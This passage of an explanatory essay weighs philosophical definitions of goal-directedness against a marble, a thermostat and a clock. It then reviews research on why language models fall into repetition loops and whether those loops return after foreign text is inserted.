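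Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, says that "purpose" is another name for the reference signal in a living thing. Processes inside the organism set this signal, so an observer can only infer it from the state in which the organism keeps its inputs. He thought psychologists had missed this partly because a diagram in Wiener's 1948 book labelled the reference signal "input" and left out disturbances.

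The heating system shows how the inference works. By the earlier thermostat formula, with a gain of 99 and a reference of 20 degrees, a room that would fall to 10 degrees without heating stays at 19.9, so the heater contributes 9.9 degrees. On a colder night, when the unheated room would fall to 5, the heated room is at 19.85 and the heater contributes 14.85. The heater's contribution rises by nearly 5 degrees, while the temperature it responds to falls by only 0.05. An observer with an ordinary thermometer might conclude that the room's temperature has no effect on the heating. According to The Psychologist, Powers's theory predicts this lack of a reliable statistical relationship between an input held at a fixed value and the output that holds it there.

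To find out what a system controls, an experimenter has to disturb it. In the *test of the controlled variable*, the experimenter disturbs the system's sensory input in various ways and observes what the system does. If a variable moves much less than the disturbance should have moved it, and the system's actions account for the difference, the system may be controlling that variable.

The test also guards against mistaking the experimenter's goal for the subject's. In a standard tracking task, a person uses a control to keep a moving cursor next to a mark on a screen. Powers points out that the person could instead hold the cursor at a fixed distance from the mark. The experimenter would record a constant error, but the person would see none. The experimenter could then only stop and persuade the person to aim at the mark. Similarly, a navigator who keeps the compass reading several degrees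 off course, to correct for a known deviation of magnetic north, would look mistaken to someone who didn't know the reason.

The marble opposes disturbances, so opposition alone doesn't exclude it. If a finger presses it steadily to one side, the slope pushes back exactly as hard as the finger, and in a steep bowl the marble hardly moves. Energy does exclude it, because on the way back down the marble can release no more energy than the finger put in on the way up. By contrast, a thermostat's small electrical signal can release thousands of watts from the boiler, because the boiler has its own fuel.

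The clock has its own energy but still fails the test, because it doesn't adjust its use of that energy to oppose a knock. The escapement gives the same push whether the knock has slowed the pendulum or sped it up, and the swing returns to its usual size because friction takes more energy from a wide swing than from a narrow one. Some nineteenth-century electric clocks used a Hipp toggle, which pushes the pendulum only when its swing has become too small. Such a clock would pass the test, and it seems right to class it with the thermostat.

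This repair sorts the marble, the thermostat and the clock as most people would, but the observer has to know where the energy comes from and which of the system's changes count as its actions. Powers and colleagues admit that outside observers can't firmly identify a feedback loop that runs entirely inside a system, because a system without internal loops could behave in exactly the same way. The test is also poor at detecting failed efforts. For example, the machine that Tugby used against behavioural theories always overshoots, so it never keeps any variable steady.

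The Sun is a more serious problem for the definition. If its core shrinks slightly, the core heats up, fusion releases more energy, and the extra pressure expands the core again. If the core expands too far, it cools and fusion slows. The Sun draws on its own store of fuel, its output opposes the disturbance, and a small rise in temperature produces a much larger rise in fusion. Yet hardly anyone believes the Sun has a goal of staying the same size. Powers thought that before servomechanisms, only humans and higher animals controlled external variables in his sense. He could say that the Sun lacks a comparator and a reference signal, but the 1960 paper allows a comparator to be implicit when a device responds directly to a difference, which makes it hard to exclude the Sun.

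A stricter rule would require the system to represent its goal. Von Glasersfeld cites the demand that a genuinely purposive system construct the representation itself. That excludes the Sun, the marble and the clock, but also the thermostat, since its owner sets the dial. Nagel objected that views of this type can't make sense of biological processes such as a tadpole's development into a frog. Okasha reports that Nagel saw no useful sense in which the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire or a belief.

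### Bedau's alternative: somebody has to benefit

In Bedau's view, a system that maintains an equilibrium is not goal-directed if doing so is of no value to anything. He concludes that marbles lack this value and that no amount of machinery would supply it.

Bedau supports this with two examples of a marble in a bowl. In the first, the marble and bowl form an organ inside an imaginary creature, which keeps its balance by keeping the marble at the bottom. In the second, people set the bowl on a surface and watch the marble to measure how stable the surface is. In both, the marble rolls as it always did, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau also considers the objection that being part of a larger system, rather than providing a benefit, makes the difference. He replies that a solar system may contain a simple equilibrium system among its planets and moons without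 either system having a goal.

Bedau rejects the weaker proposal that a goal exists wherever someone takes an interest in the outcome. There may be undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and a person who cares whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. The benefit has to go to something with interests of its own, and Bedau thinks even a plant has interests.

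The marble organ does show that identical dynamics can go with different teleological descriptions, but it seems to show more about functions than about goals. The creature has the goal of staying upright, and the marble helps it do so. Okasha keeps the two notions apart because it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. He also discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water over a day. Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha doubts the biology and thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that goal and function can differ.

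Wright said that experiments with artificial lights could determine the plankton's goal. If someone moves a lamp and the plankton follow it away from any benefit the light normally brings, their movement is directed at the light. A disturbance can show which variable a behaviour tracks, but not whether tracking it benefits anyone. Requiring the goal to benefit someone wouldn't repair the definition either, because the benefit can end while the behaviour stays the same. A thermostat that still holds a condemned house at 20 degrees benefits nobody, but it would be strange if it had lost its goal when the last tenant left.

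### Accepting the marble

*The ground of optimization* instead counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. The ball still reaches the bottom after changes to its position and speed, but very few other changes. It no longer rolls to the bottom if someone turns it into a cube or puts a barrier across the slope.

Flint then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. A sufficiently intelligent robot lifts the ball over the barrier and overcomes many other obstacles that gravity wouldn't. He sees no sharp line between the ball alone and the ball with the robot, only a gradient of increasing robustness. He also doesn't accept that everything would then count as optimizing. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a bottle, but a molecule that escapes shows no tendency to return, so the bottle and its cap don't count.

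The grading shouldn't credit the ball for returning to the bottom after someone has painted it red. Tugby's definition of a disturbance excludes such cases because it counts only changes that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. By this standard an ordinary thermostat is not very robust. It keeps the room warm despite open windows and cold nights, but if someone closes the radiator valve, it keeps calling for heat while the room stays cold. Its robustness is therefore much closer to the ball's than to the robot's.

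Flint's barrier also provides evidence that a push can't. A system that obeys dx/dt = −kx gets closer to its resting state at every moment. A robot that carries the ball up and around a barrier takes it further from the bottom for a while, so that equation can't describe its path. But an ordinary marble also moves away from the bottom when it overshoots, so the experimenter has to vary the barrier and see whether the detour changes to suit it.

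He also grades systems by *retargetability*, meaning how small a change can give the system a different target while it remains an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot bring a vase to a different place. Reversing a sign in the program could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. The same sensitivity makes the robot fragile, because an equally small change can stop it working. No such small change would give a ball in a valley a different target. A tree falls in between, since growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

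By this measure, the thermostat again differs from the marble, because turning the dial with a finger can change its target from 20 degrees to 15. The clock is harder to retarget. In the example above, doubling the energy of each push only doubles the energy at which the pendulum settles. Flint cautiously suggests that retargeting may point to something like the idea of an agent.

Retargetability alone is too easy to achieve, though. In a marble run with a hinged gate, a light touch on the gate sends the marble into the left bowl instead of the right, and it settles there just as reliably. The marble run still can't get past a barrier. The two measures therefore work better together than either does alone, but Flint doesn't say how high a system must score before it has a goal in the ordinary sense. He also applies the label to whole systems and declines to ask which part does the optimizing,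 which he compares to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, so it remains unclear whose goal it would be.

Okasha questions whether goal-directedness is an objective property, a natural kind that people discover rather than project onto the world. Most of this debate assumes that it is. Nagel and Mayr did so when they tested their theories against a list of things that obviously have goals and things that obviously don't. One of Okasha's reasons for doubt is that "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology, and biologists don't use it widely. If he is right, the marble's lack of a goal is a much weaker premise than it seemed, although most people would still be reluctant to give it up.

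He also separates how people recognise a goal from what a goal consists in, two questions that Nagel treated as one. Nagel complained that nobody can observe the genetic program that Mayr thought made a process goal-directed, so people must judge by behaviour. The marble is a counterexample to the claim that having a goal consists in recovering from disturbances. Recovery could still be a sign of a goal in some systems, if the observer can rule out a slope as the cause.

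The table sets each proposal against the marble, a thermostat that heats in proportion to the shortfall, and an ordinary pendulum clock.

| What a goal requires | Marble | Thermostat | Clock | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery alone | Has a goal | Has a goal | Has a goal | Almost every stable equilibrium qualifies |
| Recovery on the system's own energy | No goal | Has a goal | Has a goal | Any powered cycle that recovers qualifies |
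| Plasticity and persistence | Has a goal | Has a goal | Has a goal | The marble reaches the bottom from every side |
| Independent variables, in Nagel's later version | Has a goal, because breaking the bowl ends the recovery | Has a goal | Has a goal, because removing the escapement ends the recovery | The result depends on what counts as law and what as structure |
| Action that opposes the disturbance, from the system's own energy | No goal | Has a goal | No goal | The Sun qualifies |
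| A representation that the system constructs itself | No goal | No goal | No goal | A developing tadpole is excluded |
| Value to something with interests | Only as part of a useful organ or instrument | Only while someone benefits | Only while someone benefits | It fits functions better than goals |
| A degree of robustness and retargetability | Very low | Low, but easy to retarget | Low | No point on the scale marks where goals begin |

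## What keeps a language model in a repetition loop?

Like a pendulum clock, a repetition loop goes through the same cycle again and again. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a model a passage about a lunar crater and used *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable token at every step. The model first produced a sentence about the crater's age. Then it wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence until the end of the printed output.

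Loops like this are common under greedy decoding. Farid had GPT-2 continue 40 short, neutral openings, such as a remark about the weather, for 320 tokens each. Thirty-seven of the 40 texts ended in a loop, and the repeating unit was typically about 23 tokens long, roughly a sentence. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 human-written sentences off after 50 characters and found that 82 percent led to repetition in Pythia, a family of open research models.

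People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.02 percent of the sentences in a large collection of Wikipedia articles repeat the sentence before them. A looping model therefore produces a pattern that is almost absent from the human text it was trained on.

Researchers had seen such loops by 2018, according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Holtzman and colleagues brought them wide attention in 2019 and noticed that each repetition seemed to make another more likely. An early mathematical theory had treated the next token as depending only on the current one. Xu and colleagues objected that such a model could not show this feedback, because the probability of a repeat depends on text much further back.

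### Each repeat makes the next more probable

To measure the feedback, Xu and colleagues wrote the repeats themselves instead of waiting for a loop to start. They put a sentence such as "I love oranges" into a model's input up to 100 times in a row and, after each copy, recorded the probability the model gave each of the sentence's tokens. Only the number of earlier copies changed, so any change in probability had to come from the repetition. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

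A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens. Further copies almost always raised the average probability, until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this *self-reinforcement*. A higher probability alone is not enough to cause a loop under greedy decoding, because a token that has risen from 1 percent to 20 percent will not be chosen if another is at 30 percent. So they also measured how often the repeated token became the most probable one, and this share rose with repetition.

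When repeated, sentences that were fairly probable to begin with rose in probability faster, and reached a higher maximum, than strings of random words. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since it tends to produce probable sentences.

The difference between sentences and random strings may be specific to small models. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* that the probability of even random strings came close to 1 after ten repeats in larger models with more training data. In a model with 7 billion weights, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

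Yan and colleagues then tested how little repetition could raise a token's probability. They replaced all but a few words in each copy with random ones. Keeping even one token unchanged raised that token's probability. When they kept two neighbouring tokens, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repeats. When other words stood between the two, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. A repeated sentence contains many such pairs, which all raise the probability of the same continuation.

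Yan and colleagues trace repetition loops to the training text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, a word became more likely to appear the more often it had already appeared in the same passage. For example, an article that has mentioned a crater five times will probably mention it again. A network trained to predict such articles learns to raise the probability of words that have already appeared. Yan and colleagues think that networks extend this regularity to longer phrases, although human writers reuse words far more than whole sentences. The same tendency is often useful. If a prompt contains several quiz questions answered with a single letter, the network becomes more likely to answer the next one with a single letter too.

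### How the copying works

Language models contain *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier tokens into the computation at the current one. Each head weights earlier tokens by how well they match what it is computing. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 research that identified some of these heads, called *induction heads*, as a copying mechanism. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it.

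Suppose the crater text has just reached "South" for the second time. The first "South" was followed by "Crater", so the score of "Crater" rises and the program appends it. The earlier "Crater" was followed by "is", so the score of "is" rises next, and the process continues to the end of the sentence.

In ordinary text, earlier occurrences of a token are often followed by different tokens, as when "South" is followed by "Crater" in one place and "Pole" in another. In a loop, every earlier occurrence is followed by the same token, and each repetition adds another such occurrence.

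Copying of this kind can't easily start a loop, though. When the model finishes the crater sentence for the first time, the text has no earlier example of what comes after "highlands", so something else has to make "The South Crater" likely then. Once the second copy has begun, the text contains an example of "highlands" followed by "The", and copying alone can keep the loop going.

Mahaut and Franzon's comparison of two kinds of repetition is consistent with this account. In one condition, the model fell into a loop by itself after ordinary text. In the other, the prompt already contained the repeated sentence twice. The model produced the same output in both conditions but computed it differently. In the spontaneous loops, it gave the repeated tokens high probabilities from the first cycle, whereas in the prompted loops the probabilities started much lower and rose quickly. One attention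 head supported only the spontaneous loops and another only the prompted ones. Two others supported both, but in the spontaneous loops they peaked only in the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that by then the model's own repeats had triggered the copying that the prompt triggers in the other condition.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what keeps a loop steady once copying has taken over. Some attention heads end up drawing almost all their information from a short stretch of recent, repeated text. In the type of network the paper analyses, the weight one token gives another depends on their content and the distance between them. In a loop, the same content recurs at the same distances every cycle, so the weights recur too, and the network arrives at nearly the same scores.

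They tested the idea by detecting each loop as it began and deleting the network's stored intermediate values for the repeated text. On prompts designed to provoke loops, this cut the share of runs that looped by more than 90 percentage points. This is good evidence that the repeated text sustains the loop. Farid reached a similar view after he tried to break loops by changing how tokens were sampled and got text no better than a well-chosen fixed temperature produced.

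No single set of components seems to cause all loops. Lazaridis and colleagues studied loops in Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. In the smallest model, reversing the output of one neuron removed the loops on the prompts they had used to find it, but in the largest they had to switch off 1,062 neurons. The neurons that mattered most also differed from one loop to another, and the researchers do not claim to have found a universal loop circuit.

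### The chance of leaving

Greedy decoding cannot leave a loop by chance because it always picks the highest-scoring token, but at any temperature above zero the program sometimes picks another. Farid calculates how often this happens from the *logit gap*, the difference in raw score between the loop's next token and the best alternative.

The formula follows from the softmax. Let a be the loop's next token, and let g(y) = z(a) − z(y) be the amount by which its score exceeds that of another token y. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z(a)/T) gives the probability of staying in the loop at this step:

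p(a) = 1/(1 + S), with S = Σ exp(−g(y)/T),

where the sum runs over every token except a. The chance of leaving is therefore S/(1 + S). At low temperatures, S is small and the closest alternatives contribute nearly all of it, so

chance of leaving ≈ m·exp(−gap/T),

where m is the number of alternatives tied for closest. Chemists use the same expression for how often molecules get over an energy barrier at a given temperature. In a loop, the gap plays the part of the barrier, although the program gets over it in a single draw.

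Self-reinforcement widens the gap, so the chance of leaving the loop falls as it continues. Farid recorded the smallest gap in each cycle of GPT-2's loops. The median was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. The table shows the resulting chance of leaving at a single step, for a temperature of 0.5 and only one alternative.

| Cycle | Gap | S = exp(−gap/0.5) | Chance of leaving, S/(1 + S) |
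|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.487 | 33% |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.0095 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 3.63 | 0.0007 | 0.07% |

The approximation m·exp(−gap/T) gives 49 percent in the second cycle, which is too high because the gap there is smaller than the temperature. By the sixth cycle the two formulas give nearly the same result.

Real loops are easier to leave than the table suggests, because the probabilities of the many unlikely alternatives in GPT-2's vocabulary add up at a temperature of 0.5. If the chance of leaving were really 0.07 percent per cycle, a loop would need about 990 more cycles to have an even chance of ending. But Farid found that at a temperature of about 0.53, the median loop had an even chance of ending before the 320 tokens ran out, enough for about a dozen cycles of typical length.

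Farid also checked the formula against GPT-2's loops. He inferred the gap from how the chance of leaving a loop changed with temperature, and the result was typically within 7 percent of the measured gap. A close match was almost guaranteed, because the formula follows from the way the program samples. The more important finding is that the gap grew between the second cycle and the sixth in all 36 GPT-2 loops he compared. His paper is a single-author preprint, and it measures the gap only in models with at most a billion weights.

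### Why sampling eventually breaks the loop

Whether a loop can last forever depends on how the gap grows. If it widened by the same amount in every cycle, the chance of leaving would shrink by about the same factor each time. Suppose the chance is 10 percent in one cycle, 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Over infinitely many cycles, these chances add up to 20 percent, so the loop would have at least an 80 percent chance of never ending.

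Farid found that the gap usually levels off instead. The curve that fitted most loops best was

g(c) = g∞ − (g∞ − g(2))·exp(−(c − 2)/τ),

where c is the number of the cycle, g∞ is the ceiling and τ sets how many cycles the approach takes. For GPT-2, the median ceiling was 4.2 and τ was three to four cycles.

With an upper limit on the gap, the chance of leaving the loop also has a lower limit. If that chance stays at r per cycle, the probability that the loop survives N more cycles is (1 − r)^N, which approaches zero as N grows, however small r is. With r at 0.07 percent, the loop has about a 50 percent chance of surviving 990 cycles and a 0.1 percent chance of surviving 9,900.

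This guarantee rests partly on extrapolation. The runs were only 320 tokens long, and a curve without a ceiling fitted better in 15 of the 36 GPT-2 loops. Farid also argues that a network's scores are bounded in practice, so no gap can widen without limit.

The guarantee also doesn't help much in a text of ordinary length. When GPT-2 generated three 200-token samples per opening, 68 percent of the texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5, and none at 0.9 or above. A text that leaves one loop can still fall into another. One run at 0.55 fell into two loops and stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens before getting out.

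### Loops in newer models

Newer and larger models also loop. Pipis and colleagues tested open *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same long phrase appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures. The rate was 76 percent for a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 1.5 billion weights and 37 percent for one with 32 billion.

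Some of the models were trained on reasoning written out by a larger model, their teacher. One such student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30 percent of its responses under greedy decoding, compared with 4 percent for its teacher. Harder problems also led to more loops. Pipis and colleagues infer that loops often start where a model has learned its task imperfectly. If the correct next step in a proof is hard to predict, for example, the model may restate a known fact because that is easier.

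A small artificial task shows how a repetition loop can arise. A network had to find its way through a set of connected points from a start to a goal. In the training examples, each move went forward with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. At one junction the path split into five branches, and the network failed to learn which one led to the goal. It gave each branch a probability of about 0.14, so going back to the start became the most probable single move. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable move, so many of the network's paths went back and forth between the start and the junction.

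In this task, a loop can form without any self-reinforcement. The probability of going back stayed roughly constant no matter how many times the network had already gone back. When Pipis and colleagues changed one training example in a thousand to a path that looped endlessly, the probability rose towards 1 as the loop went on. So self-reinforcement need not be built into this kind of network, and a very small amount of repetitive training data can produce it. They saw the probability of repeated text rise in the same way in real reasoning models.

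Newer models also loop at ordinary temperatures. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 models for long factual lists at the default temperature of 0.7. The smallest model looped in seven of eight runs when asked to list the 88 constellations. In one run, most of the first 47 entries were correct, and every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans. The largest model, with 31 billion weights, looped in five of eight runs when asked for the episodes of *The Wire* with its reasoning switched on, and in none with it switched off. These prompts were chosen because they cause trouble. On a separate set, the four models looped in 46 of 384 runs, or 12 percent.

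Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less often, and *LoopGuard* reports that they take longer to start looping. But in Farid's tests of the Pythia family, the ceiling on the gap rose from 3.0 in a model with 70 million weights to 4.8 in one with a billion, so the larger models were harder to get out of a loop. None of these studies tested the largest commercial models.

### A stable pattern without a target

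A repetition loop shows that a pattern can last without a goal. The network computes scores from the text so far, the program picks a token, and the longer text makes the next repeat a little more probable. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting, but no step in this process compares the text with a target sentence. The repeated sentence can be a fact about a crater or a string of random words that an experimenter typed in.

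The two systems also differ when nothing disturbs them. A heater has nothing to correct in a room that is already at 20 degrees, but a loop grows stronger with every repeat. GPT-2's median gap grew tenfold between the second cycle and the twentieth, although greedy decoding never departed from the pattern and so left no error to correct. This is positive feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues left out of their definition of purpose.

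Positive feedback can settle into a steady pattern when it runs into a limit. When a microphone picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker, the noise grows until the amplifier reaches its maximum output. The result is a howl with a steady volume and a steady pitch that nobody set.

The activity inside a looping network also changes less with each cycle. At each token, Farid compared the activity in GPT-2's final layer with the activity one cycle earlier. The difference, as a fraction of the activity's overall size, fell from 0.51 in the first cycle to 0.013 in the twelfth. It then stays at around 0.01 rather than reaching zero, because the text keeps getting longer. Since the network computes its scores from this activity, the scores also stop changing much from one cycle to the next, and the gap levels off.

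The gap has a ceiling because the text eventually becomes so full of copies that one more makes almost no difference. In Farid's curve, the gap covers roughly a quarter of its remaining distance to the ceiling in each cycle, so that distance shrinks exponentially, as the chilled room's distance from 20 degrees did. But as we saw with the marble in syrup, a curve of this shape doesn't show that anything is measuring the distance, so it doesn't show that the ceiling is a target.

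### Did training give the loop an aim?

Training works by negative feedback, in which the training program measures how far the network's predictions are from the token that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A defender of goals might argue that this gave the network the aim of predicting text, and that a looping network is still pursuing it. Farid compares training to adjusting the length of a pendulum until it resonates with an outside force. In that comparison, only whoever adjusts the pendulum has a target and measures the distance from it.

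During generation, a language model can't measure the error that guided its training, because there is no real next token to compare with the one it picked. A thermostat does measure an error while it heats a room. The model's weights stay fixed during generation, but that doesn't explain the difference, since the thermostat's wiring stays fixed too.

The loop is also a poor result by the standard used in training. If the aim were to produce text like the training text, a page that repeats one sentence fifty times would clearly fail, and nothing in the loop detects that failure.

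Each step may still be a sensible prediction. A web page that has already repeated a sentence ten times, perhaps because of a software fault, may well repeat it an eleventh time. In training, the earlier copies would have come from the page, but in a loop the model generates them, so each prediction becomes part of the evidence for the next. A series of reasonable predictions can therefore lead to a page that training never favoured.

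Training may have given the network, or the characters it writes, other kinds of aims. A reasoning model's text often reads as if someone were trying to solve a problem. But loops tend to get in the way of such aims. On a contest problem that involved pairing letters into two-letter words and finding a probability, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating that each word was the sorted pair and never reached an answer. The model may still have had aims, but an aim of solving the problem would not explain the repetition.

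Some loops in newer models are harder to classify. Lazaridis and colleagues use the term *doom looping* for runs in which a model revisits and rephrases a fact it can't settle for thousands of tokens. They suspect that the model lacks the knowledge to finish, but their experiments do not establish the cause. The text reads like an attempt to correct errors, so a reader could reasonably think that its speaker wants to get the answer right. Verbatim loops are a better comparison for a character's recovery, because copying can explain them whatever the repeated sentence is about.

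## Does a settled text loop return after foreign text is inserted?

Even if a repetition loop runs to the end of a text, that doesn't show it would return to its pattern after being interrupted. A book on a table also stays where it is, but if someone slides it ten centimetres to the left, it doesn't move back.

Most of the evidence about repetition loops concerns whether text stays in a loop. The logit gap that Farid measured determines how often sampling breaks a loop, not where the text goes afterwards. One of his runs fell into two loops, but the second would count as a return only if it repeated the same sentence as the first.

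### Why the old sentence should come back

The loop is likely, in principle, to return because the earlier copies are still in the input. Suppose a model has written the sentence about the South Crater ten times. An experimenter types "My uncle sells boats." and lets the model continue. The text now contains ten full stops before the experimenter's own. Nine are followed by "The" and one by "My", so the attention heads that copy earlier continuations favour "The". After "The", all ten examples continue with "South", and the model can repeat the whole sentence.

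The text just contains more examples of the old continuation than of the new one, so the loop would recover the way a marble does. The *LoopGuard* experiments support this account, since deleting the network's stored values for the repeated text stopped most loops.

Other factors besides copying also influence the next word, though, so the model might go on to describe the uncle. Measuring how often the loop returns requires an experiment.

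### Leaving and returning are separate chances

A simple model shows why nobody can read the chance of return off an undisturbed run. Suppose that at each step a text is either in its loop or out of it. If it is in, it leaves with probability a. If it is out, it returns with probability b. Let pₙ be the probability that it is in the loop after n steps. Then

pₙ₊₁ = (1 − a)·pₙ + b·(1 − pₙ),

and this probability settles at b/(a + b). With an invented leaving chance of 1 percent and return chance of 20 percent, the text spends 0.20/0.21, or 95 percent, of its time in the loop.

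A text with a leaving chance of 0.05 percent and a return chance of 1 percent also spends 95 percent of its time in the loop. The two differ greatly after a disturbance. If an inserted sentence knocks a text out of its loop, the probability that it is back in the loop n steps later is

b/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ].

After ten steps this is 86 percent for the first text and 10 percent for the second. A third text might have a 1 percent chance of leaving the loop at each step and never return once it has left. Even so, 74 percent of its undisturbed 30-step runs would stay in the loop throughout and look stable.

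The model also shows why a disturbance test needs undisturbed runs for comparison. The first text is out of its loop 5 percent of the time even without a disturbance, so two undisturbed runs will be in different states about 9 percent of the time. The *stochastic floor* is the rate at which two undisturbed runs from the same start end differently through random sampling alone. An experimenter who ignores it will attribute chance differences to the inserted text.

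In real text, the chance that the loop returns probably varies with what the experimenter inserted and how much of the earlier text the model can still read.

### Injections into a model that continues its own text

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, used a stochastic floor to measure leaving and returning. The study is a single-author preprint, most of whose experiments use gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A program gave the model a text to continue, added the continuation to the text, and gave the longer text back, for 30 steps. "Loop" is broader here than in "repetition loop" because the text could settle into a theme or manner without repeating any sentence.

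At step 15, the program inserted 5 to 400 tokens from a late stage of a different run, so the inserted passage was the kind of text the model might have written itself. For each disturbed run, Kaplanski made two undisturbed runs from the same start.

To compare texts, he took the last 4,000 characters of each at every step, which is about six or seven of the model's continuations. Another network turned each excerpt into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. He compressed the lists and used an algorithm to sort them into 12 clusters. A run has "returned" if it is back in its old cluster. Its recent text is then broadly similar to what it was, but need not repeat any earlier phrase.

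Two undisturbed runs from the same start ended in different clusters 35 percent of the time. The table shows how much the insertions added to this rate, based on 200 disturbed runs for each insertion length.

| Tokens inserted | Ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run | Excess over the floor | Changed cluster at the insertion and ended in that new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 7 points | 3.5% |
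| 50 | 51% | 16 points | 7% |
| 200 | 62% | 27 points | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 32 points | 16% |

Kaplanski estimates that inserting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, is enough to change half of the endings. Most of those endings would have differed without any insertion, so the runs are less fragile than this estimate makes them sound. The curve also levels off at around 67 percent, so longer insertions in this range have little additional effect.

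Kaplanski reports how many runs stayed in their cluster after the 400-token insertion and how many left and returned. Of the 200 runs, 131 were in the same cluster just before and just after the insertion, and 69 had changed cluster. By the final step, 13 of those 69 (19%) were back in their original cluster, 32 were still in the new one, and 24 were somewhere else.

Even that may overstate how much the model recovered. A 400-token passage takes up about 1,600 of the 4,000 characters that Kaplanski measured just after inserting it. By the last step, the measured text no longer includes the passage. A run could therefore seem to leave its cluster and return even if the model's own writing had hardly changed.

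The result also depends on how finely the algorithm sorts the texts. With a different algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically, 68.5 percent of runs, rather than 34.5 percent, changed cluster at the 400-token insertion, and 39.5 percent stayed in the new cluster to the end.

The content of the insertion mattered too. Off-topic, encyclopedia-style paragraphs of any length changed the endings about as rarely as chance did. A model that continues as before after an irrelevant paragraph may never have left its pattern, so its behavior is weak evidence that it can return.

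### When recovery is only forgetting

In these runs, the program kept only the most recent 12,000 characters of text. Kaplanski reports that about 36 percent of runs escaped for good after a 400-token insertion, meaning that they changed cluster at the insertion and ended outside their original cluster. By his counts, however, the figure is 28 percent (32 plus 24 runs out of 200). A rate of 36 percent would require 72 runs, but only 69 changed cluster at all.

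He then repeated the experiment with the full history in the input. Lasting escape passed 50 percent at about 400 tokens and reached 75 to 80 percent by 1,500 tokens.

Kaplanski attributes the difference to forgetting. As the model adds text, the limited-memory program cuts the oldest part, and he says the inserted passage is usually gone within 10 to 15 steps. If the run drifts back after that, the model hasn't overcome the passage, because the passage is no longer in the text it reads.

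This is a serious confound for any recovery experiment that limits memory, but judging by Kaplanski's numbers, it is probably not the whole explanation here. The model wrote about 600 characters per step, so it added about 8,400 in the 14 steps after the insertion. A 400-token passage should still have been within the last 12,000 characters at the end, while most of the text from before the insertion was not.

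The two experiments also seem to differ before the memory limit could have any effect. With full history, at least half the runs must have changed cluster at the 400-token insertion, since half changed and did not return. With limited memory, 34.5 percent changed, but the text was then only about 11,600 characters long, so the program had not yet cut anything. The clusters depend on which texts the algorithm sorts, which may explain part of the gap that Kaplanski attributes to memory.

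The full-history runs give some evidence that a loop can return while the foreign passage is still in the input. At 1,500 tokens and above, about 96 percent of runs changed cluster at the insertion, as expected, since the passage filled the whole measured stretch. Only 75 to 80 percent ended outside their original cluster, so about a fifth of the displaced runs had returned to it.

More runs returned to their original loop when the inserted text was repetitive. Kaplanski usually made long insertions by joining passages from several runs, but in one experiment he repeated a single passage to the same length. The share of runs that permanently escaped their original loop then fell to between 54 and 58 percent. He suggests that repeated content gives the model a clearer signal to recover from. If copying alone decided the outcome, the repeated passage should have been harder to leave, because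 it contained more copies to continue.

Kaplanski also tested loops that kept no history, so each output replaced all of the previous text. At each step, the model either paraphrased the text or summarized and negated it. Replacing the text with an insertion inevitably changed nearly all the endings, because none of the original remained to return to. When the program showed the model the insertion for one step and then kept the model's own output as the next text, only 12 to 32 percent of endings changed.

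### Shaking the loop without changing the text

Farid tried three ways of breaking GPT-2's exact loops by changing how the text was sampled. The first raised the temperature as soon as a loop began, the second deleted the text back to the start of the loop and sampled again, and the third used feedback to keep adjusting the temperature. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

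At a fixed temperature of 0.7, at most 6 percent of GPT-2's texts ended in an exact loop, down from 68 percent at 0.3. But coherent text appeared only in a narrow range of temperatures between repetition and nonsense, and some openings had no such range.

According to Farid, the text keeps the model in the loop, whereas the three methods change how randomly it samples. Raising the temperature is like shaking the marble's bowl. The marble leaves more often, but the bowl keeps its shape, and the marble can roll back in when the shaking stops.

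This explanation fits the heating better than it fits the deletion, because the deletion removes the repeated copies. But the deletion leaves the opening that led to them, and Mahaut and Franzon found that in spontaneous loops the repeated tokens are probable from the first cycle. A new attempt from the same opening may therefore produce the same sentence or a similar one.

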